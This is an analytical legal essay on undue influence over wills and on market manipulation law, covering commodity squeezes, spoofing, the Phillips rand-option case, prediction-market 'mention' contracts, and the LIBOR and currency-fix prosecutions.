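The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, concluded that undue influence over wills is too hard to prove. Its report *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) points out that the influence often happens "behind closed doors", and that the person responsible is often close to the testator. By the time anybody challenges the will, the testator is dead.

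The Law Commission's draft bill would let a judge infer undue influence if there were reasonable grounds to suspect it. The judge would have to consider the suspected person's conduct in relation to the will, any relationship of influence with the testator, and the circumstances in which the will was made. If the judge drew the inference, whoever relied on the will would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the testator had acted freely. Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025) notes that the bill would not change what counts as undue influence, so persuasion would remain legal.

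The government welcomed the report in May 2025 but has been slow to act on it. That November, the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, complained of "no movement" (Law Society, *No will to act on wills reform*). On June 30, 2026, the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told the House of Commons that the government was taking its time to consider the report and would respond "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026).

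### Edith's house

Suppose Edith has died and her sons want the house back. What they have to prove depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the sons must show | What Grace must then do |
|---|---|---|
| English law, lifetime gift | Edith trusted Grace with her finances or was under her sway, and the gift calls for an explanation | Produce evidence that Edith chose freely |
| English law, will | Coercion is the most probable explanation | Nothing, unless the sons have a strong case for her to answer |
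| Law Commission's draft bill, will | There are reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence | Prove that Edith chose freely, if the judge draws the inference |
| US *Restatement*, will | There was a confidential relationship, and the circumstances were suspicious | Produce evidence that Edith chose freely (some states require her to prove it) |
| British Columbia statute, will | Edith depended on Grace, or Grace had the potential to dominate her | Prove that she did not exert undue influence |

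If Grace has only her own word as evidence, she will probably lose the house under the English rule on lifetime gifts, because she ran Edith's finances and six years of paid care do not readily explain a gift of that size. She will probably keep it under the present English rule on wills, because gratitude is at least as likely as coercion. Under the draft bill, her control over Edith's visitors could give the judge grounds for suspicion, and Grace would then have to prove that Edith acted freely.

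Suppose Edith saw a solicitor alone, explained why she preferred Grace to her sons and corrected a detail in the draft, much as Anna Rea did. Grace would then have a good defence under every rule, even if she had told Edith that she would have nowhere to live after Edith's death. But if Grace threatened to withhold Edith's insulin and the sons can prove it, the gift should fail under every rule.

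The difference between the two English rules can matter when a lifetime gift defeats a will. Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) describes a mother who gave her daughter money to buy a house, which cancelled gifts that her last will had made to her sons and others. The judge found no evidence of coercion, but the challengers won on presumed undue influence. If the mother had instead made a new will in the daughter's favour, they would have had to prove coercion.

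### Whose idea of a normal gift?

To decide whether "ordinary motives" explain a gift or whether it is "unnatural", a court has to compare it with what people usually do, and most people leave their property to their families. The legal scholar Ray Madoff argued in *Unmasking Undue Influence* (1997) that US courts use undue influence doctrine to protect families from testators who prefer somebody else. If so, a man's will is more likely to be overturned if he leaves everything to a friend his children dislike than if he leaves everything to his children after they nagged him for years.

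English judges have sometimes made a similar mistake. The trial judge in Anna Rea's case treated her decision to cut her sons' share after almost 30 years as evidence against Rita, but the Court of Appeal thought the old will's age was a reason to make a new one. Sloan also describes *Hughes v Pritchard* (2022), a case about mental capacity, in which the Court of Appeal criticised a judge for considering whether a testator had been fair to his relatives, even though testators are entitled to be unfair.

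The case for the presumption is that dependence makes direct proof scarce. A carer who isolates an old woman also removes the people who might have witnessed the pressure. Like the adverse inference from lost evidence, the presumption puts the burden on the person who is likely to know most. But the comparison is imperfect, because Grace has not destroyed any evidence. If she is honest, she may have no other witness either.

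The criticism applies more to evidence about who inherits than to evidence about how the beneficiary behaved. Controlling a bedridden woman's visitors is suspicious whether a carer or a son does it. The Law Commission's three factors mostly concern such behaviour and do not mention whether the gift is conventional, although judges could also consider other factors. Its proposal is therefore better than a presumption that depends on whether a gift seems natural. It would still be hard on a carer who had never heard of undue influence and did not know to send Edith to a solicitor alone.

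## When is a market price artificial?

In undue influence cases, judges compare a gift with the gifts people ordinarily make. Similarly, in market cases they compare a price with the one that ordinary buying and selling would have produced. They can't condemn a trader merely for moving the price, because every purchase tends to raise it a little and every sale to lower it. Nobody objects when a pension fund sells a million shares, even though it knows the sale will push the price down.

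The main US statute on the subject is the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers contracts based on wheat, copper, currencies and much else. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces it. The Act forbids manipulating prices without defining manipulation, so courts have supplied four elements. As the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025) restates them, the government must prove that:

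1. the defendant had the ability to influence market prices;
2. an artificial price existed;
3. the defendant caused it; and
4. the defendant specifically intended to cause it.

A price is artificial if it does not reflect legitimate forces of supply and demand. The second element of manipulation, that the price was artificial, therefore concerns effect, while the fourth concerns intent and requires purpose. A defendant can be liable for attempted manipulation even if the price never became artificial, but must have intended to make it artificial. The word "legitimate" causes most of the difficulty, because a manipulator's orders are also part of supply and demand.

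### Cargill's wheat

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. The buyer is "long" and the seller is "short". Most traders never handle any wheat, because a short seller has to deliver it only if they haven't bought an offsetting contract before trading ends.

Suppose short sellers must deliver 100,000 bushels of wheat in Chicago by Friday. Wheat costs $2.15 a bushel elsewhere, but no train can bring it in time. One company holds most of the long contracts and also owns nearly all the wheat in the city that is suitable for delivery, so it can demand $2.50 and the short sellers will pay. Traders call this a squeeze. The sales are real and the company has told no lies, but the price reflects the short sellers' lack of alternatives more than anyone's need for flour.

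The Eighth Circuit's *Cargill, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1971) concerned a squeeze of this kind. The Secretary of Agriculture had found that Cargill, a large grain company, and four of its officers manipulated the price of May 1963 wheat futures. Cargill controlled almost all the deliverable wheat in Chicago while building a large long position. At the end of the last trading day, it offered to let the short sellers close their positions only at prices well above the earlier market.

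Judge Gibson and his colleagues upheld the Secretary's order. They thought the test had to be practical, because people will always invent new methods of manipulation. They asked whether someone had intentionally produced "a price which does not reflect basic forces of supply and demand".

Nobody could observe what the wheat contract would have cost without Cargill, so the government compared the closing price with price movements in earlier years, the prices of futures for other months and other cities, and the price of actual wheat. If May wheat futures in Chicago suddenly cost far more than July futures there or May futures in Kansas City, a general shortage of wheat does not explain the difference.

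Such comparisons can show that a price is unusual, but an unusual price may be legitimate. A flood that closed the railway into Chicago would produce the same pattern. Showing that a price is artificial therefore also requires evidence of how the shortage arose and who exploited it. One reason not to blame the short sellers for waiting until the last day is that they could reasonably expect more than one seller. Another is that futures would be less useful to farmers and millers if everybody had to prepare for a squeeze.

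### DRW's bids

The CFTC later tried to define an artificial price without such comparisons in its case against Don Wilson and his trading firm, DRW. In 2010, DRW began buying a new futures contract based on interest rate swaps. In these swaps, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other a rate that moves with the market.

The exchange set a settlement price for the contract every day, and one side then paid the other based on how that price had changed. DRW noticed that this arrangement favoured the long side, which gained when interest rates rose. Suppose rates start at 3 percent. If they rise to 4 percent, the long party receives $1 million and can lend it for $40,000 a year. If they fall to 2 percent, it must pay $1 million but can borrow it for $20,000 a year. In an ordinary swap, whoever holds these payments normally pays interest on them, which removes the advantage. The new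 contract had no such rule, so it was worth more to the long side than an ordinary swap.

The exchange nevertheless based the settlement price on ordinary swaps unless traders made suitable bids or trades during a fifteen-minute window each afternoon. DRW bought contracts from two brokerage firms, Jefferies and MF Global, at prices it considered too low. Starting in 2011, it placed hundreds of bids in the window over several months. No one accepted them, but the exchange used them to set higher settlement prices, and the firms on the other side had to pay DRW the difference.

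Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*, writes that Wilson admitted trying to move the price and that he succeeded. The CFTC argued that this made the price artificial, because a price that somebody has intentionally influenced no longer comes from legitimate supply and demand.

In 2018, after a trial without a jury, Judge Richard Sullivan rejected the theory that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate in itself and that the resulting price is artificial by definition, as the law firm Skadden (2018) summarises it. The Jim Hamilton Blog (2018) reports that Sullivan called a CFTC expert's conclusions "absurd", "near religious" and "circular".

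The circularity matters because the CFTC had to prove both an artificial price and an intent to cause one. If intent to move the price makes the price artificial, anyone who intentionally moves a price satisfies both elements, and requiring both adds nothing. The Third Circuit made the same kind of objection in Farrell's case, where prosecutors argued that intent to hinder an investigation was also enough to satisfy "corruptly".

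Sullivan also found that DRW had a legitimate economic reason for its bids, because it thought the contract was worth more than it was offering and would have been happy to buy at those prices. Anyone who thought the bids were too high could have sold to DRW and profited if they were right. "It is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction", he wrote. The attempted manipulation claim also failed, because DRW had not tried to create a price it believed was wrong.

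The decision seems right about the definition. A company that offers $50 a share for a rival trading at $40 also intends to raise the price, and the higher price gives other investors accurate information about what a buyer will pay. DRW's timing is more troubling, because it chose to bid in the fifteen minutes that determined its daily payments, and there were so few other traders that its own bids could set the price. But the exchange had invited bids in that window so that it could use them.

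The ruling conflicted with the CFTC's position in several large settlements. According to Skadden, the agency had concluded in those cases that trading meant to affect a settlement price was attempted manipulation, even if the trades also had a legitimate purpose such as hedging (offsetting a risk). The CFTC's chairman, J. Christopher Giancarlo, noted that the DRW case involved the powers the agency had before Congress added new ones in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

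### Rules that do not require an artificial price

One of the new provisions bans *spoofing*, which means placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Suppose a trader wants to buy ten copper contracts cheaply. She places enormous sell orders slightly above the current price. Other traders see them, expect the price to fall and lower their own asking prices. She buys her ten contracts and cancels the large orders. The prosecution doesn't need to work out the proper price of copper, because the offence consists of placing an order she means to cancel.

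Michael Coscia used computer programs to do this in 2011, often in less than a second. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions. Coscia had argued that the ban was too vague because honest traders often cancel orders too, and some orders are cancelled automatically if the market moves. The judges answered that those traders want their orders to be filled under certain conditions, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid being filled. On one exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders and fewer than one in a thousand of his large ones. DRW's bids would pass this test, since DRW was willing to buy.

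CFTC Rule 180.1, issued under another Dodd-Frank provision, is broader. It forbids anyone to "intentionally or recklessly" use a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud in connection with a swap or futures contract. Congress modelled the provision on securities law, where the Second Circuit and other courts had already held that the government need not prove an artificial price.

| | Price manipulation | Spoofing | Rule 180.1 |
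|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful conduct | Causing an artificial price by any method | Placing an order meant for cancellation | Using deception or a manipulative device |
| Artificial price needed? | Yes, except for an attempt | No | No |
| Mental state | Specific intent to cause an artificial price | Intent to cancel before anyone accepts | Intent or recklessness (a criminal conviction also requires wilfulness) |

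The older prohibition is still useful because it covers people who abuse market power without deceiving anybody. The short sellers in *Cargill*, for example, could see that they were in trouble.

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Rule 180.1 normally lets traders keep valuable information private unless their silence would make another statement misleading. For example, a farmer who has seen disease in her own wheat can sell futures without announcing it. The rule is therefore hard to apply to a trader who buys without making any statement.

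### Phillips and the 12.50 barrier

Neil Phillips ran a British hedge fund, Glen Point Capital. In October 2017, when a dollar was worth about 14 South African rand, he expected the rand to strengthen after a party leadership election. The fund paid about $2 million for a "one-touch barrier option", which would pay $20 million if a dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any moment before the option expired on January 2.

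The election went as he had hoped, and on December 18 the rate fell to 12.52 before rising again. Shortly after midnight London time on December 26, with American and European markets closed for Christmas, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand. He said he wanted to trade through 12.50, and he told the banker to accept whatever prices buyers were offering.

The banker sold $25 million, then $50 million, then $200 million, and kept selling in batches. The rate fell from about 12.58 to 12.499 in less than an hour, after sales of $725 million. Phillips immediately told the banker to stop and get proof of the price.

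The fund now held around 9 billion rand that he did not want, and the rate soon returned to 12.545. Suppose it had bought its dollars back at that rate. Even if it had received only 12.499 rand for every dollar it sold, the lowest rate of the night, the calculation would be:

- $725 million × 12.499 = about 9.06 billion rand
- 9.06 billion rand ÷ 12.545 = about $722.3 million
- Loss on the currency = about $2.7 million
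- Payment from the option = $20 million

The trades made little sense as a way to buy rand, but they were a cheap way to collect $20 million. They were still risky. Buying back so many dollars would itself have raised the rate, and if it had reached about 12.85, which was within the previous week's range, the currency loss would have wiped out the whole payment.

The dollar kept falling. By December 28 it was worth 12.2678 rand, so the fund could sell its rand at a profit. The fund also held a second option with a barrier at 12.25. After Phillips said they "might need to do a job on it", a trader sold $35 million and pushed the rate through that barrier too. The first option had not yet reached its expiry date, so it might well have paid out without the Christmas trades. To prove that those trades made the difference, the prosecution would have had to show what the currency market would have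 done without them.

Prosecutors avoided this by charging Phillips under Rule 180.1. He argued that the jury should have to find that the exchange rate was artificial and that his only purpose was to deceive the other party to the option. His expert suggested that he might have had another purpose in buying rand, which was to keep the fund's exposure to the currency, because the fund would no longer gain from a stronger rand once the option paid out.

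The trial judge instead told jurors to decide whether Phillips would have traded at the same times and in the same amounts without an intent to deceive. If so, the trades were not manipulative, even if he also intended to deceive. Nor were they manipulative merely because he knew they would affect the rate. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud and acquitted him of conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to time served, two years of supervised release and a $1 million fine.

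The Second Circuit affirmed the conviction in September 2025. It held that prosecutors who prove fraudulent intent need not also prove an artificial price, and that a person can have a criminal purpose alongside others. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*).

### Can intent alone make a trade manipulative?

Phillips's best argument is that he did not fake any trades. He sold $725 million, the buyers received it, and the option's terms set no condition on why the rate crossed 12.50. Traders rarely explain their trades, and Rule 180.1 doesn't generally require them to. Morgan Stanley, which ultimately owed the $20 million, was selling rand that night to protect itself against the option.

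The prosecution answered that his trades sent a "false pricing signal". People who watch an exchange rate assume that buyers of rand want rand, or at least expect to gain from owning it. Phillips was buying rand to trigger the option. Bankers from Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, the fund's broker, testified that knowing this would have mattered to their decision to pay.

This brings back part of the question that Rule 180.1 was supposed to avoid, because one needs a standard to call a signal false. The standard is now what the trader believed rather than what the market would have done without him. DRW would probably still win. The firm might not have bid in that window without wanting to raise the settlement price, but it believed the contract was worth at least what it offered. Phillips, by his own messages, had no such reason to accept any price at midnight.

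Suppose a mining company needs $725 million worth of rand for wages and taxes, and also owns Phillips's option. If it buys the rand on the day the bills fall due, knowing that this will trigger the option, it has done nothing wrong. If it buys a week early, in the middle of the night, to make sure it gets the $20 million, it would probably be guilty under the trial judge's test, even though it needs all the rand. That result seems defensible, because the company chose when and how to buy for the effect on somebody else's obligation.

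Intent to move a price should therefore not be enough for liability, as the takeover bid shows. The case is much stronger when a trader stands to collect a separate payment and makes a trade that would not be worth making without it. Investigators can check both facts against contracts and trading records, so the jury doesn't have to rely entirely on guesses about what the trader was thinking. Careful traders are still harder to catch. Phillips told his colleagues and his banker what he was doing, in calls and chats that were available at trial. A trader who gave the same orders in smaller amounts, with a plausible note about hedging, might never face charges.

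### Contracts that one person can settle

Event contracts pay out if a stated event happens, and people trade them on exchanges called prediction markets. A trader may be able to make the event happen with a few words, whereas moving the rand takes a great deal of money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a podcaster says "avocado" on Friday's show. The podcaster buys 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each, says the word and turns $1,000 into $10,000.

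The four-element test gives little help here. One can ask what wheat would have cost without Cargill, but there is no baseline for how often a podcaster should mention avocados. The contract also settled correctly, because the podcaster did say the word. Rule 180.1 applies more easily if the podcaster has misled other traders, for example by promising never to say it.

The CFTC's first enforcement action for manipulating a prediction market involved misleading statements of that kind. Randall (2026) reports in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* that George Santos, a former congressman, traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading messages to move its price. In a settlement on July 31, 2026, he agreed to return $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off CFTC-registered platforms for three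 years.

On September 22, CFTC staff issued an advisory about contracts on whether a named person will say certain words, attend an event or interact with somebody. Exchanges may not list contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, and the staff will now presume that these "mention market" contracts are. An exchange that wants to list one must show that it has adequate safeguards. The advisory does not ban the contracts or create new legal duties. The staff will consider four matters:

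- whether the person has independent legal or professional obligations that would deter manipulation;
- whether outsiders could manipulate the result by pressuring or paying the person;
- whether others can verify what the person did, under substantial public scrutiny; and
- whether the exchange has designed its surveillance and trading limits for the risks of that particular contract.

The second matter is important because the person who decides a contract's outcome may not be the one who profits. *CFTC flags manipulation risk in prediction market contracts tied to individual conduct* (Randall, 2026) gives the example of a contract on whether an executive will shake hands with a named person at a conference. A trader could arrange the handshake by introducing them. The executive would have no bad intent, and the handshake would be genuine.

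Controlling which contracts an exchange lists is a better response to such cases than trying to prove afterwards why two people shook hands. It also does little harm, since few businesses need to insure against a podcaster's choice of words. The presumption is harder to justify for a contract on whether a central bank governor will announce a resignation. One person controls that event too, but investors may have a serious reason to protect themselves against it. Such a contract might pass the four-part review, because a governor usually has strict professional duties and makes such announcements in public.

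## When is a benchmark submission dishonest?

Phillips had to sell $725 million to push an exchange rate where he wanted it, but until recently a bank employee could nudge the London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) just by submitting a slightly different number. LIBOR was a benchmark meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Lenders used it to set the interest on loans, and traders used it to settle derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In 2012, contracts worth well over $300 trillion depended on LIBOR, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

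Each submission was a bank's answer to a question, so the criminal cases were more about whether the answers were lies than whether the rate was artificial.

### How banks set the rate

Every working day, the British Bankers' Association asked a panel of banks for the rate at which each "could borrow funds" from other banks just before 11 a.m. It published a separate LIBOR for each currency and each length of loan, from overnight to 12 months. The banks had usually not taken out such a loan that morning, so an employee called a submitter had to estimate the rate from recent loans, prices in related markets and what brokers said.

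The dollar panel had 16 banks. The association's agent ranked their answers, discarded the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other eight.

Suppose the banks submit these rates for a one-month loan, in percent:

- lowest four: 4.25, 4.26, 4.26, 4.27
- middle eight: 4.28, 4.28, 4.29, 4.29, 4.30, 4.30, 4.31, 4.31
- highest four: 4.32, 4.33, 4.33, 4.34

The average of the middle eight is 4.295. One of the banks that submitted 4.28 holds derivatives that will pay it a month's interest at LIBOR on $15 billion, so it would gain from a higher rate.

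| What the bank does | LIBOR | Extra payment to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Submits 4.28 | 4.295 | None |
| Submits 4.31 instead | 4.29875 | $46,875 |
| Submits 4.50 instead | 4.30 | $62,500 |
| Submits 4.50, and persuades the other bank at 4.28 to do the same | 4.30625 | $140,625 |

Discarding the extremes limits the damage but does not prevent it. The agent discards the 4.50, but 4.32 then replaces 4.28 in the middle eight, which raises the average. The other parties to the derivatives lose what the bank gains.

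In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed a submitter in London to ask for a higher one-month rate. His traders were due to receive interest on about $15 billion. The submitter had expected to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295%. LIBOR was the average of the middle eight submissions, and the other seven were all 4.29%, so it came out at 4.29063%. On $15 billion, that increase was worth roughly $7,800.

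### Why the American convictions fell

A jury convicted Connolly and a colleague, Gavin Black, of wire fraud and conspiracy in 2018. The prosecutors had to prove that the submissions were false. They argued that there was one true answer each day, the lowest rate at which Deutsche Bank could borrow, and that the submitters had given a different rate to please the traders.

In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the Second Circuit reversed the convictions. The trial evidence showed that a bank could often have borrowed at several different rates. The law firm Davis Polk notes that submitters regularly adjusted their pricing tool's figures to reflect brokers' estimates, even when no trader had asked them to.

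The word "could" also mattered. Arnold & Porter (2022), another law firm, explains that a question about the rate a bank "could" get is hypothetical and has a range of true answers. If Deutsche Bank could have asked for a loan at 4.295, received an offer and accepted it, then 4.295 was a true answer, whatever the submitter's motive. The prosecutors had not shown that any submission fell outside that range.

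The decision affected other defendants. A judge vacated the conviction of Timothy Parietti, who had pleaded guilty in 2016 and paid a $1 million fine, according to JURIST's *US federal judge vacates ex-Deutsche Bank trader’s conviction of conspiracy to commit* (2022). American prosecutors also dropped their charges against Tom Hayes, a trader then better known for his conviction in London.

Lord Leggatt, who later wrote the UK Supreme Court's judgment in Hayes's case, pointed out that under the American test no inflated submission could ever be false, because a bank can always find somebody willing to lend to it at more than the market rate. Suppose an estate agent thinks a house will fetch $500,000 but values it at $480,000 because her brother wants to buy it. Although the house could sell for $480,000, she has deceived the owner, who asked what she thought it would fetch.

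### Hayes, Palombo and the motive for a number

Hayes traded derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. Between 2006 and 2010 he asked submitters, brokers, and traders at other banks to help move the yen LIBOR in his favour. In 2015 a London jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, which is an agreement to dishonestly harm other people's economic interests. He received 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo of Barclays received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR, a similar benchmark for the euro.

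Hayes admitted trying to influence the submissions. His defence was that on a given morning several rates were equally justifiable, and he had only asked submitters to choose from the high or low end. If the choice was between 1.23 and 1.24, he wanted them to pick whichever suited him. He said he had never asked for a rate that the submitter did not believe in.

The trial judge's directions left Hayes little room to argue this. The judge told the jurors that, as a matter of law, a submission could not be a genuine or honest assessment if the submitter had taken any account of trading advantage, even if the submitter would have chosen the same number anyway. Since Hayes had admitted asking for helpful numbers, the jurors had only to decide whether he had done so dishonestly.

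The Court of Appeal repeatedly upheld this approach. In 2024 it added that the LIBOR question had only one right answer, because a bank with several offers would take the cheapest. Lord Leggatt agreed that a bank with real offers at 2.50 and 2.53 percent would take the loan at 2.50. But he reasoned that a submitter without any offers might believe only that the rate would be somewhere between the two, and that it would be "irrational optimism" to assume the lowest.

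In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. Lord Leggatt reasoned that a submitter who proposes a rate is giving an opinion about the bank's cost of borrowing, and that the statement is false if the submitter does not hold that opinion. Whether the submitter holds it is a question of fact for the jury. Jurors may treat a wish to help a trader as evidence of a lie, because it is a motive for lying, but a submitter with that motive may still be telling the truth.

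The three approaches give different results for a submitter whose bank could have borrowed at 2.53 percent.

| What the submitter thinks and does | Hayes's trial judge | UK Supreme Court | *Connolly* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks every rate from 2.50 to 2.53 is equally likely, and picks 2.53 to help a trader | Not genuine | Genuine, if the jury believes this account | Not false |
| Thinks 2.51 is right and 2.53 is too high, but submits 2.53 to help a trader | Not genuine | Not genuine | Not false |
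| Thinks 2.53 is right, considers what would help a trader, and submits 2.53 | Not genuine | Genuine, if the jury believes this account | Not false |

The UK Supreme Court's approach seems the best of the three because it alone separates the submitter who lies from the other two, but it is also the hardest to apply. Connolly's submitter had said that the rate was looking like 4.29 before he changed it to 4.295, which suggests that 4.29 was his real opinion. But he might have answered that nobody can estimate the rate on a hypothetical loan to within 0.005 percentage points. A submitter who spoke to the traders before writing anything down would leave even less evidence.

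Lord Leggatt said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes and Palombo each. Much of the evidence against Hayes came from long interviews he gave prosecutors under a cooperation agreement, from which he later withdrew.

### A rule against self-interest

The trial judge's position is easier to defend as a rule of conduct than as a definition of a lie. Averaging works well when guesses that are too high roughly cancel out guesses that are too low. If all the submitters choose whichever end of their range makes money for their banks, the errors cancel only if the banks' interests happen to balance. The benchmark can therefore be wrong even though every submitter sincerely believes their rate is justifiable.

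Nikolaus Bömcke, who helped design EURIBOR and was the main author of its code of conduct, said in a witness statement that a bank could choose between two equally appropriate rates for commercial reasons. He and his colleagues had expected the views of 64 banks to produce a balanced result. That is plausible if the banks act separately, but much less so if one trader asks several banks and the brokers who advise them for favours.

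Lord Leggatt accepted that LIBOR's published definition did not permit banks to consider their own trading advantage. But prosecutors had charged Hayes with agreeing to procure false or misleading submissions, not with breaking the association's rules, and they had expressly said that the definition imposed no legal duty. A submitter could break the rule against self-interest without lying, just as a football player can break a rule by handling the ball without lying.

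### The other traders

The Serious Fraud Office, the UK agency that brought the cases, decided not to seek a retrial of Hayes or Palombo. In its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025), it said a retrial would not be in the public interest, partly because both men had already served their prison sentences.

On October 7, 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders and submitters: Jonathan Mathew, Jay Merchant, Alex Pabon, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham. The Serious Fraud Office did not oppose their appeals. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026) reports that the five were sentenced to between two and eight years. The commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo.

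Two days later the Court of Appeal also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader. His case was harder because he had pleaded guilty, so no judge had misdirected a jury in his case. Bittar said he had pleaded guilty on the wrong legal basis, according to Harris-Davison (2026) in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*. The Serious Fraud Office had opposed his appeal. The judges said they would give their reasons later.

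By then, the courts had overturned eight of the agency's nine convictions over the two benchmarks. The ninth was Peter Johnson's, who had also pleaded guilty. The agency said in August 2025 that it considered his conviction safe, but the reasons in Bittar's case could affect that view.

### Trading around the currency fix

Currency markets have no closing price, so companies often use a benchmark called a *fix*. In 2011 the WM/Reuters fix was the average price of actual trades from 30 seconds before the hour to 30 seconds after it.

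A company that needs pounds can agree to buy them from a bank at the 3 p.m. fix, whatever that turns out to be. The bank usually charges no fee and instead tries to profit by buying the pounds for less beforehand. Buying gradually during the day is called *pre-hedging*, and is normal. But if the bank buys aggressively just before 3 p.m., it can drive up the fix and charge the customer more for all the pounds, including those it bought earlier at a lower price. Deliberately driving up the fix this way is called *ramping*.

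Traders at different banks can also work together. In May 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the price of dollars and euros. Some of their traders had coordinated in an online chat room known as "the Cartel". Prosecutors charged the banks under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices together, so they did not need to identify a false statement.

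Cases against individuals had mixed results. In 2018 a jury acquitted Richard Usher, a former JPMorgan trader, and two other members of the chat room. In 2019 another jury convicted Akshay Aiyer, another former JPMorgan trader, of conspiring with competitors to fix prices in emerging-market currencies. He received eight months in prison, and the Second Circuit upheld his conviction in 2022. In an antitrust case, prosecutors don't have to prove that the traders lied, but they must still prove that the traders agreed not to compete.

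### Mark Johnson's trade for Cairn

Mark Johnson, who ran currency trading at HSBC, faced fraud charges over a single large trade. According to the Second Circuit's *Johnson v. United States* (2025), Cairn Energy, an oil and gas company, hired HSBC in 2011 to convert about $3.5 billion into pounds. Before Cairn chose a bank, Johnson told its adviser that banks offering a discount on the fix, a benchmark exchange rate, would make up the money by ramping it, which means trading to push the rate up.

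On December 7 Cairn ordered £1.2 billion at the 3 p.m. fix, then raised the order to about £2.25 billion at 2:28. At 2:54 HSBC still had to buy £1.2 billion. Johnson told a colleague by phone that Cairn would "squeal" if the rate went above 1.5730 dollars to the pound. HSBC bought the remaining pounds in the last six minutes, and the pound hit its highest price of the day at the fix. When Cairn complained, the colleague suggested that Russia's central bank had also been buying.

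Traders measure such movements in pips, or hundredths of a cent. Every extra pip in the fix cost Cairn about $225,000, and HSBC made around $7 million from the trade.

Johnson could argue that Cairn was partly responsible for the spike. He had warned Cairn's adviser that if HSBC had only 30 minutes' notice, its buying would "cause a lot of noise". The contract called for two hours' notice of the full amount, but HSBC got 32 minutes. The trader who bought the pounds testified that he had worked as he normally would.

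The prosecutors gave the jury two theories of fraud. The first was that Johnson had misled Cairn about ramping and so deprived it of information it needed to control its own assets. This "right-to-control" theory did not require an intent to cause harm (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The second was that he had misused Cairn's confidential information in breach of a relationship of trust. The jury convicted him in 2017 without stating which theory it accepted, and he served a two-year sentence.

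In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the right-to-control theory in *Ciminelli v. United States*. Johnson then asked for a writ of *coram nobis*, a rare order that corrects a conviction after the sentence is over. The Second Circuit thought the evidence that he had misled Cairn was strong, but the right-to-control theory was no longer law. The remaining theory was weak because, under its contract, HSBC was not Cairn's adviser and owed it no special loyalty. A currency dealer also has to use what it knows about a customer's order, since it must buy the pounds before it can deliver them. In July 2025 the Second Circuit told the trial court to grant the writ and set the conviction aside.

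This result does not make ramping acceptable. Cairn could have protected itself with a contract that forbade ramping, or by paying to fix the exchange rate in advance. But customers are poorly protected if they must foresee every trick to have a remedy, especially if they have never made a trade of that size before.

### Offences written for benchmarks

British prosecutors had to use conspiracy to defraud because no specific offence covered LIBOR at the time. Section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012 now makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark. The section also covers conduct, such as trading, that creates a misleading impression of a price or interest rate and may affect a benchmark. Prosecutors no longer need to prove a conspiracy, but they must still show that a submission was false or misleading, so Hayes's argument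 about a range of honest answers could arise again.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, is broader. It covers people who "ought to have known" that what they submitted was false, which is close to negligence, and any other behaviour that manipulates a benchmark's calculation. A separate EU regulation of 2016 requires supervised banks to keep conflicts of interest from affecting their submissions. Hayes's trial judge wanted a similar requirement, but as a definition of honesty.

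### Replacing opinions with transactions

Regulators also reduced the need for opinions in setting benchmarks. LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025) notes that the last LIBOR rates ended in 2024, although EURIBOR continues. The main dollar replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. The Bank of England calculates a similar rate for sterling. EURIBOR now uses real transactions where there are enough of them.

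A bank can still influence a rate based on transactions, but it has to pay to try, whereas a LIBOR submitter could change its number for free. Suppose a benchmark is the average rate on $50 billion of overnight loans, weighted by size, and one bank borrows $1 billion of that. If the bank deliberately pays one percentage point too much, it spends an extra $27,400 on interest that night and raises the benchmark by 0.02 points. If it also holds derivatives that pay it the benchmark rate on $15 billion, it gains about $8,200 on them, so it loses money overall. It would need a position of more than $50 billion to profit.

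This protection is weaker when somebody holds a very large position or has to trade anyway. HSBC had to buy £2.25 billion whether or not it wanted to move the fix, so concentrating its purchases in the last few minutes cost it little. The WM/Reuters fix used real trades throughout the scandal. In 2015 its operator widened the window for major currencies from one minute to five, so a bank that wants to push the fix up now has to keep the price high for longer.

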